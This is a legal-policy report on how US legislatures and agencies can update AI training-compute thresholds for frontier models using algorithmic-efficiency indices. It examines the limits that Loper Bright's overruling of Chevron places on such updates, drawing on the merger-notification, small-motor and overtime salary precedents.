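# Delegating updates of AI compute thresholds to US agencies after the end of Chevron deference

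## Compute thresholds and the US law on who may change them

A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a law applies to an AI model or its developer. American lawmakers have mostly set it at 10^26 operations. The threshold becomes outdated as developers find ways to reach the same performance with less computation, so a legislature that wants to keep it current has to decide who may change it and by what procedure. Until 2024, federal agencies had some room to adapt old statutes by reinterpreting unclear wording. The Supreme Court took much of that room away in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so an agency's power to change a threshold now depends far more on what the statute expressly grants.

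### Training compute and the 10^26 line

Developers train a model by running it on very large amounts of data to adjust its internal numbers, called parameters. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually given in floating-point operations (FLOP). Engineers measure a chip's speed in operations per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100 processor, which is rated at 312 trillion operations per second and performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, a developer would need about 44,000 of these chips running for twelve weeks to reach 10^26 operations.

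Regulators like training compute as a measure because more of it tends to produce a more capable model, developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it. Capabilities are hard to test, and mostly testable only once the model exists. But compute is a rough stand-in for capability, which is itself a rough stand-in for danger, so Heim and Koessler want regulators to use a threshold only as a first filter, to pick out the models that deserve closer examination. Some developers face unnecessary paperwork if the threshold is too low, and a model that deserves examination may get none if it is too high.

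When lawmakers first adopted the threshold of 10^26 operations, it was a little above the compute used for the largest known models. The Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, noted in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* that the most capable models of the time had used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, and that a training run above 10^26 would have cost more than $100 million.

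Gains in algorithmic efficiency, meaning better training methods and model designs, then make the threshold less effective. Suppose the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every year (an invented rate). A model that took 10^26 operations in 2024 is matched in 2026 by one that took 2.5 × 10^25. The newer model has the same capabilities that worried the legislature, but its developer has no obligations under the law. The largest companies would probably stay above the threshold for a while, since Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. The law would first miss capable models from developers slightly behind them.

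Efficiency gains are a reason to lower a threshold, but Heim and Koessler also list reasons to raise it. Experience may show that models just above the line pose little risk, and as computation gets cheaper, the same line catches smaller firms that can less easily bear the duties. A legislature can weigh these reasons itself, decide that the threshold should follow efficiency alone, and leave an official only the arithmetic. Lawyers call the official's act ministerial because it involves no choice. The legislature can instead let an agency weigh the reasons, which gives the agency more power and its opponents more to challenge.

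The calculation also requires a standard way of counting compute, and Heim and Koessler found none in 2024. They propose counting only the main training run. By their figures, later refinements such as fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specialised set of data) usually added about 1% to the total, though methods have changed since. But they also cite estimates that such refinements can improve a model as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. Unless the statute specifies what counts, two officials using the same formula could reach different totals.

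US export controls in the 1990s used a similar threshold for computer hardware, defining a supercomputer by its theoretical speed in millions of operations per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly. According to the Institute for Law and AI, the unit of measurement itself eventually became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. Prompt updates to the number would not have fixed the problem with the unit.

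### Where thresholds stand in December 2026

President Biden brought the 10^26 figure into federal policy with Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. Developers of models above this threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, security measures and safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Biden meant both numbers as placeholders and directed the Department of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

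California's legislature tried two other designs in 2024, in two versions of a bill, SB 1047. The version the state Senate passed in May covered any model above 10^26 and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained above that line in 2024. The second clause would have kept pace with efficiency gains without anyone changing a number, but developers could not have been sure whether it applied. In the final version, legislators dropped that clause and gave a state agency the power to set a new figure from 2027. If the agency did nothing, 10^26 would have remained the threshold. They also added a floor of $100 million in training cost that only a new statute could have changed. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

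The laws that states did enact are simpler. In June 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which was then awaiting the governor's signature. All three define a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model on which others can build) trained with more than 10^26 operations. Some duties apply to every developer of such a model, while heavier ones, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers whose revenue also exceeds a set amount. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) confirms that Illinois has since enacted SB 315.

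California's law has applied since January 2026 and New York's takes effect in January 2027, according to Tam (2026), in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, while Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that California provides for periodic review of its definitions and New York for rulemaking. A similar Utah bill, HB 286, also used a 10^26 threshold. It died in the state Senate this year after the White House wrote to the majority leader to oppose it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

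Congress has enacted no frontier AI statute. In August, the law firm Steptoe's selective *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with sexual images published without consent. In November, Tam found that the congressional proposals for mandatory frontier duties had not become law. On December 2, Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) still described the states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation. The existing federal measure is an accord that the heads of the main AI companies signed with President Trump in September, which AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) calls voluntary.

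*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills in early December: the MONITOR Act, a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, and the FRONTIER Act, which starts from a threshold of 10^26 and would let a Commerce official update it. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The AI Incident Reporting Act, which is on Steptoe's list, goes further in one respect, since its sponsor would have the Secretary of Commerce set the thresholds by regulation from the start.

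Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers under a Republican president, and Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects the divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain. One large bill, the annual defense authorization, was still moving at the start of December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push to add chip export restrictions to it, which are separate from thresholds for models.

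### Statutes, regulations and the Administrative Procedure Act

A statute is a law that a legislature enacts. A regulation is a rule that an executive agency issues, generally under power granted by a statute. An agency may clarify a statutory definition but may not override it. If Congress writes a threshold of 10^26 into a statute without authorizing an agency to change it, only another act of Congress can change it to 5 × 10^25.

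Agencies can act more often than Congress and can build technical expertise that congressional offices lack. A statute has more democratic legitimacy and is not open to some of the legal challenges that can defeat a regulation. Congress can combine these advantages by writing a starting definition into the statute and giving a named agency the power to replace or refine it. A statutory provision that grants such a power is called an express delegation.

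The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs how federal agencies use powers of this kind. In the ordinary procedure, called notice-and-comment rulemaking, an agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, answers them, publishes a final rule and usually waits another 30 to 60 days before the rule takes effect. The Institute for Law and AI estimates that it takes between several months and several years to get from proposal to final rule. If efficiency doubled every year, as in the illustration above, a two-year procedure would produce a threshold four times too high, unless the agency updated its figures along the way.

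The same act lets people harmed by a rule challenge it in federal court. A judge can set the rule aside if the agency exceeded its statutory authority, skipped a required step or failed to give adequate reasons.

### Chevron deference and its end

Whether an agency has gone beyond its statute often depends on what an unclear word means. For forty years, courts applied a rule to such questions from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). A court first asked whether the statute was ambiguous on the point. If it was, and the agency's reading was reasonable, the court had to accept that reading even if the judges would have preferred another.

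In 2011, a court applied Chevron deference to a numerical limit in a dispute over electric motors. Congress had told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors" but had defined the term only loosely. In 2010, the department issued a regulation covering motors from 0.25 to 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was not small. The court found that the statute could be read either way and upheld the department's figure as reasonable.

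In June 2024 the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright*. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, and an agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them. The Institute for Law and AI thinks the motor rule would be harder to defend today. The department could still argue that Congress had implied a power to define the term, but if that failed, the court would compare the two sides' definitions and pick the better one.

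In her *Loper Bright* dissent, Justice Elena Kagan warned that courts would "play a commanding role" in settling questions such as "[w]hat rules are going to constrain the development of A.I.?" The Institute for Law and AI argues that this probably somewhat overstates the decision's effect on AI. *Loper Bright* does not stop an agency from defining a term when Congress has explicitly directed it to, and a statute with wording like that of Executive Order 14110 would likely give Commerce a secure power to define and update compute thresholds.

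The two positions are compatible, since Kagan was concerned with statutes that leave a technical question open, and the institute's reassurance applies to statutes that assign the question to someone. The institute gives an example of an open question. Suppose Congress enacted the May 2024 text of SB 1047, which covers models as capable as those trained above 10^26 in 2024, but named no agency to work out the equivalent amount of compute each year. Any agency that published a figure would have to argue that Congress had implied the power, and the outcome would depend on the wording and the judge. The institute adds that agencies that expect lawsuits over their authority may regulate more timidly. It also notes that an agency with express power to update a compute figure may have no power to switch to another measure if compute stops being a useful one.

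### How an update can take effect

There are three main ways to adopt a new threshold. An agency can issue it as a regulation through notice-and-comment rulemaking. Congress can assign the task to an independent body, whose members the President cannot freely dismiss, to the extent the Constitution still allows such protection. Under legislative ratification, an official calculates the threshold and submits it to the legislature, and it has no legal force until the legislature enacts it.

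Most of the law described here is federal and only partly applies to the states. The nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from handing its legislative power to others, comes from the US Constitution and does not bind state legislatures. State courts apply limits on delegation under their own constitutions, some of them stricter than the federal one. The Administrative Procedure Act covers only federal agencies, and *Loper Bright* concerns how federal courts read federal statutes. A drafter in California or New York has to start from the state's own case law and administrative procedure act. Federal precedent may persuade a state judge on these questions but does not settle them.

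## Calculating a new threshold from an efficiency index

An efficiency index is a published measure of how much less computation developers need, year by year, to reach the same model performance. With an index in hand, updating a compute threshold takes one division:

new threshold = old threshold ÷ efficiency gain since the base date

The base date is the date for which the legislature considered the old threshold right. Researchers usually give the efficiency gain as a yearly multiple. A gain of 3x a year means a third of the compute is enough for the same performance after one year and a ninth after two, so a threshold of 10^26 operations falls to 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. At 6x a year it falls to 2.8 × 10^24, and at 50x to 4 × 10^22.

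The last three of these rates come from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which gives a central estimate of 6x and a range of 1x to 50x. The two ends of that range would produce very different laws. At 4 × 10^22, a developer would reach the threshold in twelve weeks with about 18 Nvidia A100 chips, which many university departments could afford, instead of 44,000.

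### Where the rates come from

Most published rates trace back to Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows trends in AI and computing. The figure of 3x comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). *Algorithmic progress in language models* fitted a formula to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. The formula predicts a model's error from its size, the amount of its training data and its publication date. Newer models did better than size and data alone would predict, and the researchers converted that advantage into saved compute. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months.

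The study's more exact figure, a doubling every 8.4 months, is about 2.7x a year, which others round to 3x. At 2.7x, the threshold after two years would be 1.4 × 10^25 instead of 1.1 × 10^25. The study covers only pre-training, the main training run, and not later refinements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still relies on a 2024 study for its figure of roughly 2x to 6x a year.

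To reach 6x, the 2025 paper first places 179 models on one capability scale, using their scores on 38 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). The researchers then separated the effect of better methods from that of more compute. They took three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, and measured how much capability rises when only compute increases, a quantity they call k. They attribute the remaining yearly improvement, Δb, to better algorithms and data. The yearly efficiency gain is e^(Δb/k), or about 6x with Δb at 0.297 and k at 0.168.

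Because k appears in an exponent, small differences in it have large effects. The Llama 2 family has a k of 0.20 and yields a gain of 4x a year, while Llama 3.1 has a k of 0.12 and yields 20x. Over two years, 4x would bring the threshold to 6.3 × 10^24 and 20x would bring it to 2.5 × 10^23. Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but kept it because they had no strong reason to exclude it. An official calculating the index would face the same decision, which could change the threshold by a factor of 25.

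The highest rates are in Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI. Scher measured catch-up progress, which is how quickly the smallest amount of compute needed to reach a capability level falls after a developer first reaches that level. Using models from 2023 to 2025, he fitted a separate line for each capability level. An average of the results, with weights he chose, was about 60x a year, and the median was 16x. Taking other research into account, he expected about 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

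Two rates this far apart from the same data are a reason to doubt the data. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports yearly gains at individual capability levels ranging from about 2x to about 30,000x. An early version of the analysis produced rates around 200x because Epoch's database contained wrong compute figures for a couple of models. Scher found these errors only because he checked the models that affected the result most.

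Work published in 2026 has not narrowed the range. In February, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimated the rate at around 10x a year for all training compute, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. Its author, Anson Ho, who co-wrote both earlier Epoch papers, called the evidence "pretty shoddy". He reported that another researcher had found a bug in the 2024 paper's code, but that it made little difference to the numbers. With updated data, the interval around that paper's 3x estimate widened to between 1.5x and 64x.

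Some newer estimates are lower. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach studied a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible. He estimated 1.6x a year with the data held constant and about 2.2x with better use of data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) cites a rate of 3.22x, which researchers derived from the falling price of running openly available models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

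| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | 10^26 after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, 2026 | Small model, constant data | 1.6x | 3.9 × 10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training | 3x | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Models at the frontier of capability | 6x | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | All training compute | 10x | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| MIRI, 2025, median | Catch-up | 16x | 3.9 × 10^23 |
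| MIRI, 2025, weighted average | Catch-up | 60x | 2.8 × 10^22 |

### Choices inside the formula

The figures in the table differ partly because they are uncertain and partly because researchers were answering different questions. A legislature that writes "divide by the efficiency gain" therefore has to say which gain it means.

The statute also has to specify the date from which efficiency gains are counted. A statute modelled on the May 2024 text of SB 1047 might count from January 2024, and one modelled on California's present law from January 2026. If efficiency improves 3x a year, an update in January 2027 would set the threshold at 3.7 × 10^24 operations with the earlier date and 3.3 × 10^25 with the later one.

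The choice between frontier and catch-up progress depends on the law's purpose. If the legislature wants to cover every model that can do what a model trained with 10^26 operations could do in 2024, catch-up progress fits better, because followers can copy published methods and train small models on the output of large ones (distillation). But catch-up rates follow the most efficient developer at each capability level, so a threshold based on them would also cover many weaker models from less efficient developers. A frontier rate would exempt those developers but miss some efficient followers.

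Someone also has to choose the benchmarks. Models soon reach the top scores on most of them, sometimes within months, so an index that lasts ten years has to replace its tests several times. The result depends on how the benchmarks are weighted, too. In the method of Ho and colleagues, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without changing the questions. Heim and Koessler found no agreement on which measure of performance to use. Prediction error on text changes smoothly with compute but is a poor guide to real-world effects, while capability tests are more relevant but harder to run. Developers can also train their models to do well on particular tests, which would make the index overstate progress and push the threshold too low.

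The index also needs compute figures, which many developers do not publish. A regulator that receives reports from developers could replace some outside estimates with actual figures. But the reports would come from developers above the threshold, and an efficiency index depends most on capable models trained below it.

Efficiency gains also differ with the size of the training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the main innovations of 2012 to 2023. At small scale, they could account for less than 100-fold of the 22,000-fold gain that earlier work had estimated for those years. Their larger experiments suggest that much of the difference comes from innovations that save more compute as models grow, such as the transformer, the design behind current language models. According to Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient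 as an older design in runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Those experiments stopped at about 10^18 operations, so applying their results near 10^26 means extending the trend across eight orders of magnitude. The 2025 Epoch paper assumes the same rate at every scale, for lack of data to test the assumption.

Progress is also uneven over time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 compute levels) to the switch to transformers, with long periods of small refinements before and after it. Averaging the index over several years would protect developers from a sudden drop in the threshold, but the threshold would then adjust late to a real breakthrough. It is hard to tell early whether a jump in the index is a real breakthrough. When Ho and his co-authors tested a way of detecting sudden accelerations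 in capability on artificial data, it raised a false alarm in 38% of cases on average.

A legislature can limit the damage from a bad estimate by capping how far the threshold can fall in each update. With a cap of fourfold a year, two annual updates could bring the threshold no lower than 6.3 × 10^24, even if the measured rate were 50x. Heim and Koessler regard efficiency gains as only an upper limit on how fast a threshold may need to fall, which supports a cap. Society may get better at handling models of a given capability, and a slower reduction would then be enough.

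A floor is the lowest threshold the formula can set. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that compute-based rules would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. With a floor of, say, 10^24, the decision would return to the legislature well before that point. The statute should also specify whether the threshold may rise again if researchers revise their estimates downward.

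Congress can set the base date, the kind of progress, the averaging period, the cap, the floor and the rounding once, because these policy choices do not depend on future data. Someone will have to use new data and judgment each time to replace a benchmark, exclude an outlier, estimate a secret training run or decide whether a new training method still fits the index.

### The merger-notification formula

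US law already has a threshold that is adjusted by formula. Under 15 U.S.C. 18a, a section of the Clayton Act, companies must notify the federal antitrust authorities before they complete certain large mergers. In 2000 Congress set the lowest reporting threshold at $50 million and ordered yearly adjustments for fiscal years beginning after September 2004. The adjustments reflect the change in gross national product, the total value of what a country's residents produce, since the year that ended on September 30, 2003. The Federal Trade Commission announced a threshold of $126.4 million for 2025 and $133.9 million for 2026. The 2026 threshold took effect on February 17 and is about 2.68 times the original.

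The statute settles most of what an efficiency formula alone leaves open. It specifies the starting amount, the base year and the measure, and it refers to another provision of the Clayton Act for the method. Under that provision, the Department of Commerce determines GNP, the amounts can go down as well as up, and the Commission must publish them by January 31. The Commission calculates the new amounts from the published GNP figure and prints them in the *Federal Register* without first asking for comments.

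The fixed base year also keeps errors from building up, because the Commission starts again from $50 million every year. Corrections to old GNP data are included automatically. A compute formula should work the same way, by dividing the original 10^26 by the total efficiency gain since the base date. If the statute caps each change, the official can still calculate the full figure from the base date and then apply the cap.

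This kind of update is ministerial, so companies have few grounds to sue. A company could argue that the Commission used the wrong GNP figure or miscalculated, but not that it should have used inflation or stock prices instead, because Congress chose GNP.

Every choice a statute leaves to the official gives a challenger another argument. If the official picks the benchmarks, a developer can say they are the wrong ones, that the agency ignored a better estimate or explained itself badly, or that Congress never gave it the power to choose. Calling the result a calculation would not help much, because in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Supreme Court treated budget calculations based on uncertain estimates as more than mechanical.

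### Why an efficiency index is less settled than GNP

GNP involves judgment too, but the Bureau of Economic Analysis, part of the Commerce Department, makes those judgments without the Commission. The Bureau has published GNP figures for decades on a regular schedule and with documented methods. In 2013 it began to count research and development as investment, which, together with other revisions, raised its estimate of 2012 output by 3.6%. It also revised earlier years, so the ratio between two years, which the merger formula uses, changed much less.

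No public agency plays that role for AI efficiency. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* collects the organisation's newsletters, reports and short data analyses on the subject, and Ho's estimate of 10x appeared in a newsletter that Epoch describes as opinionated and informal. Google DeepMind, whose models a frontier law would probably cover, paid for the 2025 paper and employed two of its five authors. That does not make the result wrong, but a competitor would raise the company's involvement in a lawsuit. If Congress tied the threshold to a private body's index, it would also invite a constitutional objection to private delegation.

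The possible error is also larger for a compute threshold. A 3.6% error in GNP would move the merger threshold by less than $5 million. Replacing one published efficiency rate with another can change a compute threshold by a factor of 100 or more over two years.

Congress could write a fixed rate into the statute instead of using an index, for example by dividing the threshold by three every January. Anyone could then calculate the threshold years ahead, and officials would have nothing to decide. But if efficiency actually improved 10x a year, the threshold would be about 11 times too high after two years, and only a new statute could correct it.

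Alternatively, Congress could copy the division of labour behind the merger thresholds. One public body would produce the index, using its judgment under a method set out in law, and a different official would apply the formula to the published figure. The threshold update would then be close to arithmetic. Developers who disliked the result would challenge the index instead, so the body that produced it would need clear statutory authority for the choices it made.

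## Drafting the grant of authority after Loper Bright

The official who updates a compute threshold and the body that produces the efficiency index both need authority from Congress, and the wording of that authority affects how closely a judge may re-examine their figures. If Congress gives an agency the power to set a number, a judge checks that the agency stayed within its power and gave good reasons. If Congress uses a vague term without naming anyone to define it, the judge decides what the term means and can reject a sensible figure because another one is better.

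### What the Supreme Court decided

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) arose from a National Marine Fisheries Service requirement that herring boat owners pay for the observers who monitor their fishing. Lower courts had upheld the requirement under Chevron, and the Supreme Court agreed to decide only whether to keep Chevron deference. Six justices voted to overrule Chevron, and the Court sent the dispute back without deciding whether the requirement was lawful.

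Chief Justice John Roberts based the decision on section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires a reviewing court to decide "all relevant questions of law". The section sets a lenient standard for reviewing an agency's policy choices and findings of fact, but not for its reading of a statute. Chevron had rested on the assumption that Congress wants agencies to settle whatever a statute leaves unclear. Roberts thought this unrealistic, because many ambiguities are unintentional and Congress may never have considered the question. A court therefore has to find the statute's single best reading.

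Chief Justice Roberts also repeated an older principle, that a statute's meaning is fixed when Congress enacts it, which is a serious obstacle to updating a threshold by interpretation. Under Chevron, an agency could replace one reasonable reading with another as circumstances changed. Now, if the best reading of "large-scale model" in a 2026 statute is a model trained with 10^26 operations, the threshold will still be 10^26 in 2029, however much efficiency has improved. A fixed meaning can apply to changing facts, as in the capability test of the May 2024 version of SB 1047, but an agency still needs a grant of power to turn such a test into a binding number.

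According to the Court, Congress can still give an agency discretion by telling it to define a particular term, authorizing it to fill in the details of a statutory scheme, or having it regulate within the limits of a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable".

The Court gave two examples of statutes that let an agency define a term. One exempts certain paid companions of elderly or infirm people from federal wage rules, "as such terms are defined and delimited by regulations of the Secretary". The other requires companies to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of defects that could create a substantial safety hazard, "as defined by regulations which the Commission shall promulgate". The nuclear statute is a good model for a compute threshold, because Congress created a duty to report and let a named regulator decide what triggers it.

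A judge who finds a grant of this kind must confirm that the Constitution allows it, establish its boundaries, and ensure that the agency reasoned properly within them. The agency's choice within those boundaries need not be the one the judge would have made.

### One number under two kinds of review

Suppose the Department of Commerce lowers a threshold from 10^26 to 3 × 10^25 operations and a developer sues. The evidence supports any threshold from 10^25 to 6 × 10^25, and the judge would have chosen 5 × 10^25.

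If the statute covers models trained with "an exceptionally large amount of computation" and nobody has the power to define the phrase, its meaning is a question of law for the court. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), the judge would give the department's view weight according to how thorough the agency was, how well it reasoned, whether its position has been consistent and whatever else makes its view persuasive. A judge who still thinks 5 × 10^25 is the better reading must reject the department's figure. The judge might also conclude that the phrase sets no exact figure, in which case the department had no basis for imposing one.

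If the statute instead covers models trained with more than "the amount of computation that the Secretary shall set by rule", the judge reviews the department's threshold of 3 × 10^25 rather than having to find a number. The threshold stands if it lies within any limits that Congress set and the department considered the evidence and explained its choice.

Skidmore respect is a poor fit for a compute threshold that an agency keeps updating. Courts give more weight to an interpretation that the agency adopted soon after the statute passed and has kept since, and each update to a threshold changes the agency's position. Skidmore does help an agency whose interpretation rests on facts within its expertise, and estimates of algorithmic efficiency would qualify.

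It is also unclear how much *Skidmore* adds after *Loper Bright*. In *Mayfield v. United States Department of Labor* (2024), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, raised the problem that a court must reject an agency's reading if it isn't the best one and needs no deference to adopt it if it is. The court did not have to resolve the problem. One possible answer is that a careful agency explanation can help a judge find the best reading, as expert testimony can.

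### The small-motor rule today

The 2011 motor case, *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. Department of Energy*, depended on the statutory definition of a small electric motor. Congress had defined it by its general type and by a series of frame sizes in a 1987 industry publication. The definition gave no horsepower limit, so it was compatible with both the department's limit of 3 horsepower and the manufacturers' limit of 1.

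A court today would study the definition and the 1987 publication for itself. It would consider which motors manufacturers built in those frame sizes and how engineers used the term. The department would lose even if the manufacturers' reading were only slightly better.

The department could argue that Congress implied a power to define the term when it instructed the department to write standards for small motors wherever these would be feasible, economically justified and likely to save significant energy. These instructions give the department discretion over which small motors get a standard, but they do not clearly let it decide which motors count as small. If Congress had added "as the Secretary shall define by rule", the limit of 3 horsepower would have been a policy choice, and the department would only have had to defend its reasons.

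The 2010 rule is probably safe. The Supreme Court said earlier decisions upholding particular agency actions under Chevron remain precedents, and that reliance on Chevron is not enough reason to overrule them. The department would have to win the argument again if it wanted to move the limit to 5 horsepower. Compute thresholds lack this protection because no court upheld one while Chevron was in force.

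### The overtime salary threshold

The closest precedent for updating a compute threshold is a dispute about salaries under the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, which requires employers to pay overtime for work beyond forty hours a week. The Act exempts people who work in a "bona fide executive, administrative, or professional capacity", without mentioning salary. The Secretary of Labor defines and delimits the exemption's terms "from time to time by regulations".

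The Department of Labor has nevertheless required a minimum salary since 1938, when it set the figure at $30 a week. In general, employees who earn less than the minimum get overtime pay whatever their job. Those who earn more are exempt only if they also receive a fixed salary and pass a duties test, which looks at the work they do, such as managing a department. Salary is an easily measured but sometimes inaccurate proxy for duties, just as training compute is for capability.

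The salary figure also goes out of date. The department left it unchanged from 1975 to 2004, and by 1991 a full-time worker on the federal minimum wage earned $170 a week, more than the $155 that could qualify an executive for the exemption. When the department raised the figure in 2004, it considered automatic increases but rejected them because it found nothing in the act or its history to support them.

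| Rule | Weekly minimum | Automatic updates | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | $455 | None | In force until January 2020 |
| 2016 | $913 | Every three years | A federal court in Texas struck it down in 2017 |
| 2019 | $684 | None | The Fifth Circuit upheld it in September 2024 |
| 2024 | $844, then $1,128 | Every three years from July 2027 | Two federal courts in Texas vacated it in late 2024 |

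Robert Mayfield, who runs fast-food restaurants in Austin, challenged the 2019 rule. He argued that Congress had let the department specify which duties qualify for the exemption but had given it no power to use salary at all, so his objection did not depend on the $684 figure. The Fifth Circuit decided the case less than three months after *Loper Bright*. Nobody disputed that the delegation was explicit, so the judges only had to decide whether a salary test fell within it.

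The judges started with the verbs "define" and "delimit." To define a word is to explain its meaning, which can combine several characteristics, as "bachelor" combines sex and marital status. To delimit something is to mark its boundary. A minimum salary could do either. The judges added that a word like "executive" suggests a certain status, for which pay is a reasonable proxy. The department had also used a salary test for more than eighty years, although the court did not need that fact for its conclusion.

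The judges also limited agencies' use of proxies. If a proxy often gives a different result from the characteristic Congress chose, the agency is replacing the statutory term instead of defining it.

By then the department had issued its 2024 rule, which raised the minimum to $844 in July 2024 and scheduled an increase to $1,128 for January 2025. From July 2027, the rule would have updated the minimum every three years using earnings data, without a new proposal or public comments. Texas and a group of business associations sued. On November 15, 2024, in *State of Texas v. United States Department of Labor* (2024), Judge Sean Jordan of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas set aside the whole rule nationwide.

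Jordan applied the limit from *Mayfield* to the department's own data. Of the 12.7 million salaried white-collar employees who earned less than $1,128 a week, 4.8 million (38%) did work that qualified for the exemption but would have been denied it under the rule because of their pay. Among those earning between $942 and $1,128, the share was 51%. For decades the department had tried to exclude no more than about 10% of qualified employees, even in the lowest-paid regions and industries. Jordan concluded that salary had displaced duties as the real test.

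His 38% is not directly comparable with the old 10% target, because it is a share of everyone below the salary line, while the target was a share of the employees who qualified by their duties. In the department's data, about 30 million employees passed the duties test, and a minimum of $1,128 would have excluded about 16% of them. The old target applied to the lowest-paid groups, where the share would be higher, so the rule may still have missed the target by a wide margin. An agency that lowers a compute threshold should expect a challenger to count the harmless models above the new threshold, and should prepare its own measure of error.

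The automatic updates failed for separate reasons, which would have applied at any salary level. Congress had told the department to act "from time to time by regulations" and to follow the rulemaking requirements of the Administrative Procedure Act. Jordan read this to require a new rule, with public comment, each time the department changes the figure. He also objected that the index followed the salaries of all salaried workers in a low-paid region, regardless of their duties.

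The department argued that Congress had not prohibited indexing. Jordan replied that an agency has only the powers Congress gives it, and that when Congress wants indexing, it expressly authorizes it, as it has for certain pension and oil-lease amounts. The department also said it had often left long gaps between rules because frequent rulemaking is difficult, but Jordan did not accept that difficulty as a reason to skip the procedure.

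The best answer to Jordan on this point is that the public had a chance to comment on the formula itself before the department adopted it. An appeals court might have found that sufficient under a differently worded statute, but it would have been harder to accept here because the act refers to repeated regulations.

No appeals court has ruled on the question. A second Texas federal court vacated the rule in December 2024, and the government appealed both judgments. After the administration changed, the department asked the Fifth Circuit to pause the Texas case while the department reviewed the rule, according to Mondaq's *DOL Rescinds 2024 Overtime Rule*. The Fifth Circuit dismissed the appeals in early May 2026 without ruling on the merits, the National Law Review reported. The department then removed the 2024 text from its regulations and restored the $684 minimum. National Law Review's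 *DOL Makes It Official* (2026) notes that the department did this without public comments, reasoning that it was only carrying out the court orders. The article adds that the Fifth Circuit declined to rehear *Mayfield*.

*Mayfield* therefore binds federal trial courts in three states. Jordan's reasoning on indexing binds no other court, but other judges may find it persuasive, and a developer could cite it against any agency that tries to index a compute threshold without clear permission from Congress.

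The *Mayfield* limit on proxies also affects how Congress should define covered models. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that Executive Order 14110 contained, besides its compute threshold, a definition based on capability. It described models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. If Congress enacted only that definition and told Commerce to define its terms, a compute threshold would be the department's own proxy for dangerous capability. As the threshold fell, it would cover weaker models from inefficient developers, who could argue that compute had replaced capability as the test. Most of this argument disappears if Congress itself makes training compute the test and delegates only the number.

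### How much counts as delegation

Lawyers disagree about how many statutes contain a delegation in the Court's sense. Most of the scholarship Roberts relied on is decades old. Louis Jaffe argued in his 1965 treatise that courts should decide, as a question of law, whether a statute gives an agency discretion. Henry Monaghan argued in 1983 that courts should fix the boundaries of delegated authority. Roberts also quoted Cass Sunstein, who wrote in 1989 that an ambiguity is "simply not a delegation of law-interpreting power".

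Some commentators see little change for statutes that do delegate authority. *After Chevron* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) points out that Chevron never governed agency standards set under express grants. Chevron mattered only where a court disagreed with an agency's reading but considered it reasonable. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also reads the majority opinion as leaving review of genuine delegations unchanged.

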